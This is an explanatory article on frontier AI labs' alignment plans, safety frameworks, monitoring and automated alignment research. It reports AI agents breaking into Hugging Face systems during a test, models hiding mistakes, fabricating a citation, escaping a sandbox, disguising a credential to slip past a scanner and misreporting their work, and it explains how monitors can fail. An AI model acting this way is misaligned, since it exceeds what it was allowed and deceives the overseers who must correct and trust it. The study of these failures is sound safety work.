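# How AI labs communicate and coordinate on high-level alignment plans

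## What is a high-level alignment plan, and why do labs need one?

A high-level alignment plan is an AI company's overall account of how it will get from today's methods to very capable AI systems that are aligned. An aligned system pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. A system that pursues something else is misaligned, even if nobody notices.

The companies that need such plans are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Most of the public argument concerns Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). All three were still releasing new models in November 2026, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and two Google models among the recent releases in *AI #195*. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also train large models, as do Chinese companies such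 as DeepSeek.

### What misalignment looks like

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves). Without being asked to, the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be looking for information about how the test was scored. If so, they were working on the test in a way its designers never intended.

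That September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, drew a more exact lesson in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He notes that the agents did keep to one limit, which was not tricking people into helping them, but still took other actions outside their task, against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. For Pachocki, the central difficulty of alignment is that a lab can train a model only on the situations it thinks of, and the model then meets new ones. He separates goal alignment, whether a system tries to accomplish the goal in front of it, from value alignment, whether it holds to broad principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is strange. He grants that the boundary is blurry, but when he talks about the long-term problem he means value alignment.

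Most known cases are much smaller. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six further incidents from the previous six months. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, these included models concealing mistakes, making up a citation and looking for login credentials they had no permission to use. The concern is that a system doing a large part of a company's research could do more damage by hiding its errors than one employee could.

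### Why the question presses now

Labs already hand a growing share of their own research to AI. Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that, by this measure, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. But some 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any given time, and people could look at very little of what they did. Automatic monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the most serious went to a human.

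These are Anthropic's own figures. In November, METR published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it spent eleven weeks on internal data and staff interviews. In a passage quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

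Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot redo the analysis. The headline number is also hard to reconcile with the staff's own impressions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. The gap probably arises both because people misjudge their own speed and because faster work on single tasks adds up to a much smaller gain for the company as a whole.

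Even the lower estimates matter for alignment, because the process may reinforce itself. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that once AI does all of the research, each improvement in training produces more and better AI researchers, who then make the next improvement. He thought full automation could be anywhere from several months to several years away. A lab in that position has less time to find the faults in one model before the next one arrives. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly said in his reply to METR, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the pace of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". Whatever the pace, there is also a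 risk that a model with a hidden fault will help to build or check its own successor.

Labs need a plan because a lab that works out each step as it comes will make its hardest decisions with the least time, and with advice from systems it may not be able to trust. Pachocki thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Labs may not be able to plan this far ahead with confidence, but they can say what they would do under different outcomes. Pachocki himself describes deep learning as largely an experimental science, in which the results of a big training run sometimes surprise the people who started it, so a detailed timetable would probably be of little use. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, challenged Anthropic and DeepMind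 to publish plans. Their colleague Rob Bensinger, who wrote up the challenge, allowed for conditional plans where a lab faces a crucial uncertainty.

### Four kinds of document

People use "safety plan" for at least four kinds of document. To tell them apart, suppose a lab has just finished a model called Heron, which can do a week of research engineering without help. The lab plans to use Heron internally before selling access to it.

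| Document | Question | What the lab might write about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| High-level alignment plan | How will we get from today's methods to very capable systems that are aligned? | Heron will help us with alignment research for its successor. Our researchers will check its work in the following ways, and if the checks fail we will not train the successor. |
| Safety framework | Which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards? | Any model that can do a junior researcher's job needs stronger security and constant monitoring. Heron can do that job, so both now apply. |
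| Safety case or risk report | Is this one system acceptably safe in this setting? | Heron is very unlikely to sabotage our research while it works in-house under a monitor. Here are the test results and the argument. |
| Research agenda | Which open problems should researchers work on? | Our monitors miss some of Heron's bad behaviour. We want to find out whether signals from inside the network would catch the rest. |

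Safety frameworks are the documents that people most often mistake for plans. In early 2025, Anthropic defined its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. OpenAI called its Preparedness Framework "a living document", and Google DeepMind called its Frontier Safety Framework a set of protocols. All three companies have since revised these texts. The blog post *I read every major AI lab's safety plan* concludes that, despite its title, the frameworks were not plans. It says a real plan would name the tests and the dates, set the score that triggers each safeguard, and give evidence that the test detects the danger and that the safeguard contains it. The frameworks at the time left most of this for later.

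A lab could fix those omissions and still lack an alignment plan. With a perfect framework, Heron's makers would know when to add safeguards and when to stop, but not how to align the next model.

Safety cases and risk reports are narrower still, and an outsider can check them in some detail. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible" (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic later wrote a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and gave METR an unredacted copy to review (METR, 2026).

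The reviews also show that a reviewer can accept a conclusion without being persuaded by the argument originally given for it. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that the evidence in the original report would probably not have persuaded it. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. By November METR had found a different problem. It compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August, and judged that the public one "overall understates" how much the company's progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Even sound reports of this kind go out of date quickly, because a good argument about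 Heron is little help in judging its successor.

A lab can have an excellent research agenda without having a plan. A list of open problems doesn't determine what the lab will do if those problems are still unsolved when the next model is ready to train.

Documents often mix these kinds. Pachocki's essay contains the outline of a plan (build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment), a few items from a research agenda, and an appeal to governments. So it is usually useful to work out which question each part of a published text answers.

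### The methods that labs name

A few technical methods recur in the labs' writing. The oldest in everyday use is training on human feedback. People compare a model's answers and pick the better ones. The lab trains a second model to predict those choices, then rewards the first model for answers the second rates highly. Pachocki credits this method with making the early AI assistants possible. An AI system now usually grades the answers against a written list of principles that labs call a "spec" or a "constitution". Pachocki reports that this can work very well in the average case but is brittle in situations the training did not cover.

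Feedback also fails when the person giving it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight methods try to solve this problem, often with the help of other AI systems. For example, one AI might look for errors in code that another AI wrote and show them to a human judge, or two AIs might argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. These methods are vulnerable because the AI that helps the judge may have the same faults as the system under review.

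Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model's network, in the hope of explaining its behaviour. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a "race between interpretability and model intelligence". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) summarises the essay in its July edition. Pachocki compares the field to neuroscience, saying that researchers can explain various small mechanisms but cannot yet fully describe the behaviour of the whole.

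An easier way to see what a model is doing is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Pachocki calls this OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its training has worked. The method depends on the lab rewarding only the final result and never the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to conceal bad intentions there from a monitor. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to protect it from this kind of training pressure. Pachocki now reports that the method is getting less reliable. Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and the lab does have to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning than they were, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

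Researchers also test their tools on models they have deliberately misaligned. They might train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and see whether colleagues who do not know the phrase can detect the fault or train it away. Because the researchers planted the fault, they know the right answer, which they never do with an ordinary model. It is less clear how closely a planted fault resembles one that arises by itself.

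Pachocki thinks methods of checking models are arguably more important at present than methods of training them, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise. If he is right, a plan that describes only how the lab will train its models leaves out the harder part.

### Communicating, comparing and coordinating

A lab communicates its plan when it tells others what the plan is. Labs or outsiders can compare plans by assessing several against the same criteria. Labs coordinate only when they agree on a course of action, so that what one lab does depends on what the others do.

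Publishing an alignment plan is useful even when others disagree with it, because critics can do little with a plan that stays inside the company. Yudkowsky and Soares began their 2022 challenge by praising OpenAI, which had just published its approach to alignment research. They disagreed with the approach, which they summarized as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but they still thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had said what it was.

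Comparing plans is harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as a plan. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their strategies separately from their safety frameworks. In November 2025 it found no explicit strategy from Google DeepMind for ensuring the control or alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work), and no quantitative safety plan from OpenAI. In July it had found no estimate from Anthropic of its own chance of success. These findings cover only what the companies have published, not what their staff have written for one another, and a reviewer with a looser definition of a strategy might have graded Google DeepMind differently.

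On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards for the industry. Part of the reasoning, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, is that a cautious lab loses ground to its rivals. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it says it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. The essay communicates a proposal, which would become coordination only if at least one other lab accepted the same limits.

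The three activities also leave different kinds of evidence. A published text proves that a lab has communicated, but similar behaviour at two labs is much weaker evidence of coordination, because both may have reacted to the same accident or law.

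## What do the labs' plans say?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each spread their alignment plans over several documents. Anthropic set out its assumptions in a 2023 essay and keeps its current goals on a web page that it often revises. Readers have to piece together OpenAI's plan from blog posts, several of which the company wrote after one of its models misbehaved. Google DeepMind described its approach in a long research paper. The main things to look for in each plan are the lab's assumptions about how AI will develop, its methods, who makes the decisions, what happens if the methods fail, and whether any targets have dates.

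### Anthropic's assumptions and methods

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it did not know how hard alignment would be, and it described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, methods that already existed, such as training on human feedback, are largely enough to align very capable systems. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one.

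Anthropic planned to find out which scenario it was in and act accordingly. If the evidence pointed to the pessimistic one, it would try to raise the alarm and show that safety methods could not prevent disaster, so that governments and others could stop dangerous development. This is the kind of conditional plan Bensinger had said would be acceptable. Its weakness is that the essay contains no test for moving from one scenario to another, so an outsider can't tell what result would convince Anthropic that alignment was unachievable.

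By 2026 Anthropic was more specific about timing. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it calls it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including energy, weapons development and AI itself.

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, then checks the result with an "alignment assessment". The assessment combines behavioural tests with interpretability, and researchers also try it on models they have deliberately misaligned.

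In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, the company used the assessment in an argument about sabotage. The worry is that a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with its systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" and gave four reasons:

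- Experience with earlier models, and the incentives in training, made a consistent dangerous goal unlikely.
- The assessment had found no sign of such a goal in Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time.
- Opus 4.6 did not seem capable enough to fool the assessment.
- Opus 4.6 could do only limited reasoning without writing it down, and it was not reliable on long software tasks.

Anthropic then assessed eight ways in which sabotage might happen anyway, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

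The arguments about what Opus 4.6 could not do will weaken as models improve. Anthropic also wrote in the report that sabotage would be highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, as senior staff do, though this would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. By August, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so February's rating may not apply to later models.

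### Who decides at Anthropic, and what happens if the methods fail

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, makes some of the most important decisions about new models. Under rules Anthropic set in 2026, this officer could approve a temporary internal deployment before the alignment audit was complete, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* notes that the officer usually would. The company then had to finish the audit and seek a second approval within a reasonable period. This exception matters because the sabotage Anthropic worries about would happen inside the company.

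*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is an independent body that can choose most of the company's directors. Trust members, directors and all full-time staff can read an unredacted version of the roadmap.

The roadmap is much vaguer about what happens if the plan fails. Anthropic lists what it expects to have in place by the time AI can automate research, but doesn't say what it will do if automation arrives before those things are ready. A rule about stopping would belong in its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version came out in the same month as the first roadmap goals.

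Anthropic has slowed down at least once, delaying the pre-training of new frontier models (the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) by six weeks. The company said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Anthropic's dated goals

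Anthropic's plan is most specific about dates. Many of the roadmap's goals require different departments to work together, and Anthropic hopes that making the goals public will act as a "forcing function" that gets them to do so. It believes its Responsible Scaling Policy worked this way when the company built the stronger security and misuse protections it calls ASL-3. It also hopes the goals will inspire other developers to publish their own, which Anthropic could learn from.

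These were the goals as of 19 October 2026:

| Area | Goal | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Publish a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators (independent assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's) | 15 December 2026 |
| Safeguards | Build a system that investigates possible cyber attacks through some of Anthropic's products, with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 |
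| Several areas | Keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for signs of trouble | 1 January 2027 |
| Policy | Publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 |
| Security | Achieve a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |
| Alignment | None | None |

Outsiders can check some of these more easily than others. Anyone can see whether a policy proposal appears by 15 December, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's records of its own work are complete.

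Anthropic also publishes a log of changes, which gives some idea of how well the deadlines work. It met one goal almost three months early. It had promised to find jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic reports that its automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. The system took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. This was a good goal because Anthropic had defined success in advance and could have failed.

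In May, Anthropic also postponed the first phase of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September, so that staff could focus on more immediate security work. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of that phase, though it had done little on physical security. It also decided not to set a new dated goal on how long to keep customers' data, because it thought other internal processes would create enough pressure.

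### The alignment goal that Anthropic retired

The roadmap listed one goal under alignment, "Upholding Claude's Constitution". Anthropic set it on 19 February 2026 with a target date of 1 October, and retired it on 19 October. Under this goal, Anthropic planned to keep the public constitution up to date, use Claude to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the constitution, make its alignment assessments more systematic, and thoroughly test its own arguments that its models were aligned. It had high confidence in most of the assessment work, and moderate confidence in the checks on training data and in getting useful results from interpretability.

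Anthropic says it did most of this. The constitution is public and current. The automated assessment measures how well each model follows the constitution, and all the recent system cards (the reports that accompany new models) include interpretability evidence. The company also tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it intended.

Anthropic ran the check on training data, found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped running it routinely. A later run on another sample also flagged nothing. The data may well be clean, but the check looked for conflicts that Claude could detect, so a clean result is weaker evidence about faults that Claude shares or overlooks.

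Anthropic said it was retiring the goal "in its current form" while it spent more time considering which goals are most effective for alignment, and that it would publish more about its thinking. It had not added a replacement to the roadmap by late November. According to the roadmap, Anthropic still expects to have systematic alignment audits and other measures for upholding the constitution in place by the time AI can automate research.

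Anthropic still makes one narrower promise, to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. It had already changed this promise in July. Before then, the 90 days started with a relevant internal update to the constitution, which could come considerably earlier than deployment.

Anthropic did much of the work and explained where it fell short, so it would be unfair to call this a broken promise. Still, alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated goal.

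### OpenAI's first plan and the Superalignment team

In August 2022 Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published OpenAI's first plan, *Our Approach to Alignment Research*, which Yudkowsky and Soares praised and disagreed with. It had three parts: train AI systems with human feedback, train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI, and train AI systems to do alignment research. The parts build on one another. AI assistance helps people judge a wider range of answers, so they could use it to supervise AI doing research that they would struggle to do or check alone.

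OpenAI wanted systems that were capable and aligned enough to work faster than people at finding an alignment method for AI far beyond human ability. It did not claim to have such a method already.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to pursue this plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist. The company committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that point. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, within four years. It planned first to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and check that it was aligned. It would then stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its methods detected them.

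The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. That month Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power.

OpenAI still has teams for alignment and safety, but *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, describes the research as "the shared work of many teams". That could be a better way to get alignment methods into products, but it also means that outsiders can't point to one group with a fixed share of the company's computing power and a deadline.

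### OpenAI's approach since 2025

OpenAI's fullest general account is a 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*. Its main assumption is that AI progress is continuous. The company once thought of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. That view implied treating current systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to require, which is why OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and thinks it can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. It therefore considers iterative deployment, its term for releasing models in stages, a safety method in itself.

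A lot depends on this assumption. If one model is much more capable than the last, or dangerous in a new way, experience with the last one may not help much. OpenAI partly accepts this, saying that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive.

The statement covers three kinds of failure: misuse by people, misaligned AI, and disruption to society. OpenAI wants to stack several defences against these, so that an accident would happen only if every defence failed. It also looks for methods that improve as models do. For instance, it had already found that AI-written criticism helped people notice flaws in a model's answers. OpenAI believes more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence, but concedes that this is "not yet proven".

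OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a test of iterative deployment. OpenAI gave some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical barrier, but this one kept trying. In one case it got round the limits of its sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it) and published results it had been instructed to share only inside the company. In another it disguised a login credential so that an automated scanner would miss it. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught these behaviours.

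OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and trained the model further, partly so that it would remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something nobody would approve, and gave users better ways to inspect and interrupt the model's work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

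This is roughly how iterative deployment should work, though OpenAI judged its own fix and the replay was small. But the Hugging Face break-in happened that same month, and it came from an evaluation. OpenAI said in August that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and its biggest training runs, which it had thought were the riskiest activities.

The company then tightened its rules, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes. Small classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is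 a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed for whatever it monitors, a substantial increase for a company that is short of computing power.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that a lab should have to document its safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases. OpenAI called this goal an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants.

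The first guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In training, a lab should avoid rewarding models for cheating at their tasks and should track whether they recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought. For containment, the lab should have its own strongest models attack the sandbox to find gaps. It should also keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. A live monitor should be able to pause a run before it causes harm. The guidelines do not cover what happens after a lab deploys a model.

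OpenAI's most recent overall account of its plans is *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. A model moves from research to internal use to public release, and has to pass a safety review at each step. During research, OpenAI relies on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It now thinks the responsible course is to train frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains more access, its alignment and the controls built into the product matter more.

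OpenAI's first plan, from 2022, was mainly about how to make models aligned, while much of what it published in the second half of 2026 is about how to contain and monitor models that may not be. The company is still working on alignment, and says it has raised its alignment requirements throughout training. But the newer documents are more explicit about what protects people while models may still be misaligned.

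### Who decides at OpenAI, and what happens if the methods fail

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. In November OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear how many are.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In 2025 these thresholds applied to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put the behaviours most closely connected to misalignment, such as deliberately underperforming on tests or undermining safeguards, in a separate group of topics for further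 research. So a model could have shown the problems that an alignment plan is meant to address without crossing either threshold.

In 2026 OpenAI halted work several times because it was dissatisfied with its safeguards or its models. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes The Wall Street Journal's account of the reasons, which were that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it continued with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI made this decision on alignment grounds, though no published threshold required it. Sam Altman, the company's head, treated the cancellation as a normal product decision, since users would not have liked the model.

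OpenAI has also described longer-term limits. That September it wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement by AI "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. In OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They suggested requiring developers to show that their safeguards are good enough each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. The first test would be whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

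None of this includes a timetable for alignment like the one OpenAI announced in 2023, and the 2025 statement has no dated targets. The Superalignment team had given itself four years, which would have ended in July 2027.

### Google DeepMind

Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025. They make five assumptions. The first is that AI will continue to develop along its current technical lines for some time, and the second is that its abilities will not stop at the human level. The third is that nobody knows how long this will take, though very powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. The fourth is that AI may speed up its own development. The fifth is that progress will be roughly continuous, with no large jump in ability without a large increase in inputs such as computing power or research effort.

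Progress of this kind could still be very fast in calendar time. If AI systems did most of the research, the effort going into each new model could multiply within months, leaving people little time to react even without a discontinuous jump. Partly because the timing is uncertain, Shah and colleagues prefer methods that a lab could add to its existing training process at short notice.

They sort the dangers into four areas, which differ in who or what is at fault. The imaginary model Heron could be involved in all of them:

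- **Misuse:** a customer asks Heron to help attack a bank, and it does.
- **Misalignment:** Heron falsifies a test result, knowing that its developers would not want it to.
- **Mistakes:** Heron gives an engineer bad advice about a power grid because it doesn't understand the situation.
- **Structural risks:** thousands of copies of Heron and its competitors interact in a way that harms people, though no single system or person is at fault.

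The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment because ordinary engineering practice can deal with many mistakes, and structural risks need action by institutions more than by a lab's technical staff.

To prevent misuse, a lab should work out which capabilities are dangerous and keep them from the wrong people through security, access restrictions, monitoring and training the model to refuse. There are two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build an aligned model, using scalable oversight, which the paper calls amplified oversight, and training that covers a wide enough range of situations for good behaviour to carry over to new ones. The second assumes that the first has failed, so the lab treats the model as it would an employee who might be working against it, limiting its permissions and monitoring its actions. If Heron had a hidden goal, these measures might still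 prevent it from doing much to pursue that goal.

The paper also explains how interpretability could strengthen both lines, and how a lab might combine the results into a safety case. It has more technical detail than anything comparable from the other two companies, but it is a research paper that presents many of its methods as open problems and does not commit Google to a date or to stopping if the methods don't work. That may be partly why the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no explicit strategy from the company later that year.

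Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan and submits it to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" for approval. The passage, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, names three councils as examples but joins them with "and/or", so a reader cannot tell which of them makes the final decision.

Google DeepMind revised the framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere when people try to direct them, correct them or shut them down. It also extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments. More recent information is mostly about testing. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that the company tests its Gemini models with automated assessments and with specialists who try to break their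 safeguards.

### Meta, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs

Other large developers are better known for safety frameworks than for alignment plans. Twelve companies, including Meta, had published a frontier safety policy by August 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, which are ways people might misuse a model. Microsoft's covered similar dangers as well as advanced autonomy. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in November 2025 that the company would pursue a "humanist superintelligence" that stays within limits and under human control, but he gave few technical details.

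SpaceXAI, then called xAI, addressed loss of control in its August 2025 framework, where it said its models should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Unlike most of the other labs' promises, this one is easy to check, but a model could pass while lying almost half the time.

In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry association in December 2024. The following July, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk management framework that lists loss of control as a risk. Like the Western frameworks, it is not an alignment plan.

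### Where the plans agree and differ

The three leading labs' plans have a lot in common. Each lab uses AI to help people check AI, doesn't expect a single method to be enough, and relies on monitoring to limit the damage if a model is misaligned.

That shared reliance on monitoring is probably the plans' greatest weakness, given Pachocki's warning that monitoring is becoming less reliable. The layers may also fail together, because a model that can hide its aims from an alignment test is probably good at evading a monitor too.

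The labs differ most in how far they commit themselves. Anthropic publishes deadlines, though no longer for alignment. OpenAI has the longest public record of stopping, but it has often made the rules only after it stopped. Google DeepMind promises the least, though it explains its methods most fully.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Nobody knows how hard alignment is; AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027 | Progress is continuous, so each model helps to make the next one safe | Progress is roughly continuous but may speed up; very powerful AI is plausible by 2030 |
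| Main methods | A written constitution, alignment assessments, interpretability, internal monitoring | Stacked defences, release in stages, sandboxes, monitoring of reasoning and actions | Amplified oversight and robust training, backed by monitoring and limited access |
| Who decides | Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Long-Term Benefit Trust for high-risk cases | Company leaders, on the advice of a safety group; a board committee oversees them | One or more of several internal councils |
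| If the methods fail | Raise the alarm (2023 essay); the roadmap has no fallback | Pause training or withhold the model; never build superintelligence if it means losing control | Treat the model as untrusted and limit what it can do |
| Dated targets | Five, on security, safeguards, monitoring and policy; none on alignment since October 2026 | None in the 2025 statement; the four-year goal of 2023 ended with its team | None in the 2025 paper |

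## Can AI systems do the alignment research that the plans rely on?

OpenAI's 2022 plan, its Superalignment team and Pachocki's recent essay all rely partly on AI systems doing alignment research. The best-known defence of the idea is *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) by Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team and later joined Anthropic. Leike wrote that people only need to build an AI system that can make more progress on alignment than they can, check its work, and use the results to align the next system. On this view, they do not need to find a permanent solution to alignment themselves. In 2023 he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he thought this was "pretty likely" to work.

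His argument comes down to four claims:

1. Checking alignment research is easier than producing it, so people can supervise more of it than they could do themselves.
2. Where people struggle to check the work, other models can help them.
3. A model can be good enough to do useful alignment research while still being too limited to be very dangerous.
4. Each model can help to align a stronger one, so people can repeat the process.

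All four conditions have to hold. If Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, is already dangerous, its makers gain little from being able to check its research. A harmless Heron isn't much use either if nobody can tell its good ideas from its bad ones.

### Is research easier to check than to produce?

Leike points out that football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. For research, he cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject, although he estimates that a paper takes about 12 hours to review and over 1,000 hours to write.

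NeurIPS ran this experiment in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws a much more pessimistic lesson from it, that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first one accepted. This is compatible with 77 per cent agreement because committees reject most papers. Suppose two committees each accept 24 papers out of 100, and 12 of these are the same. They agree about 76 papers, yet each has rejected half of the papers the other accepted. If they had each picked 24 papers at random, they would still agree about roughly 64. So reviewers can recognise quality to some extent, but less well than 77 per cent agreement suggests.

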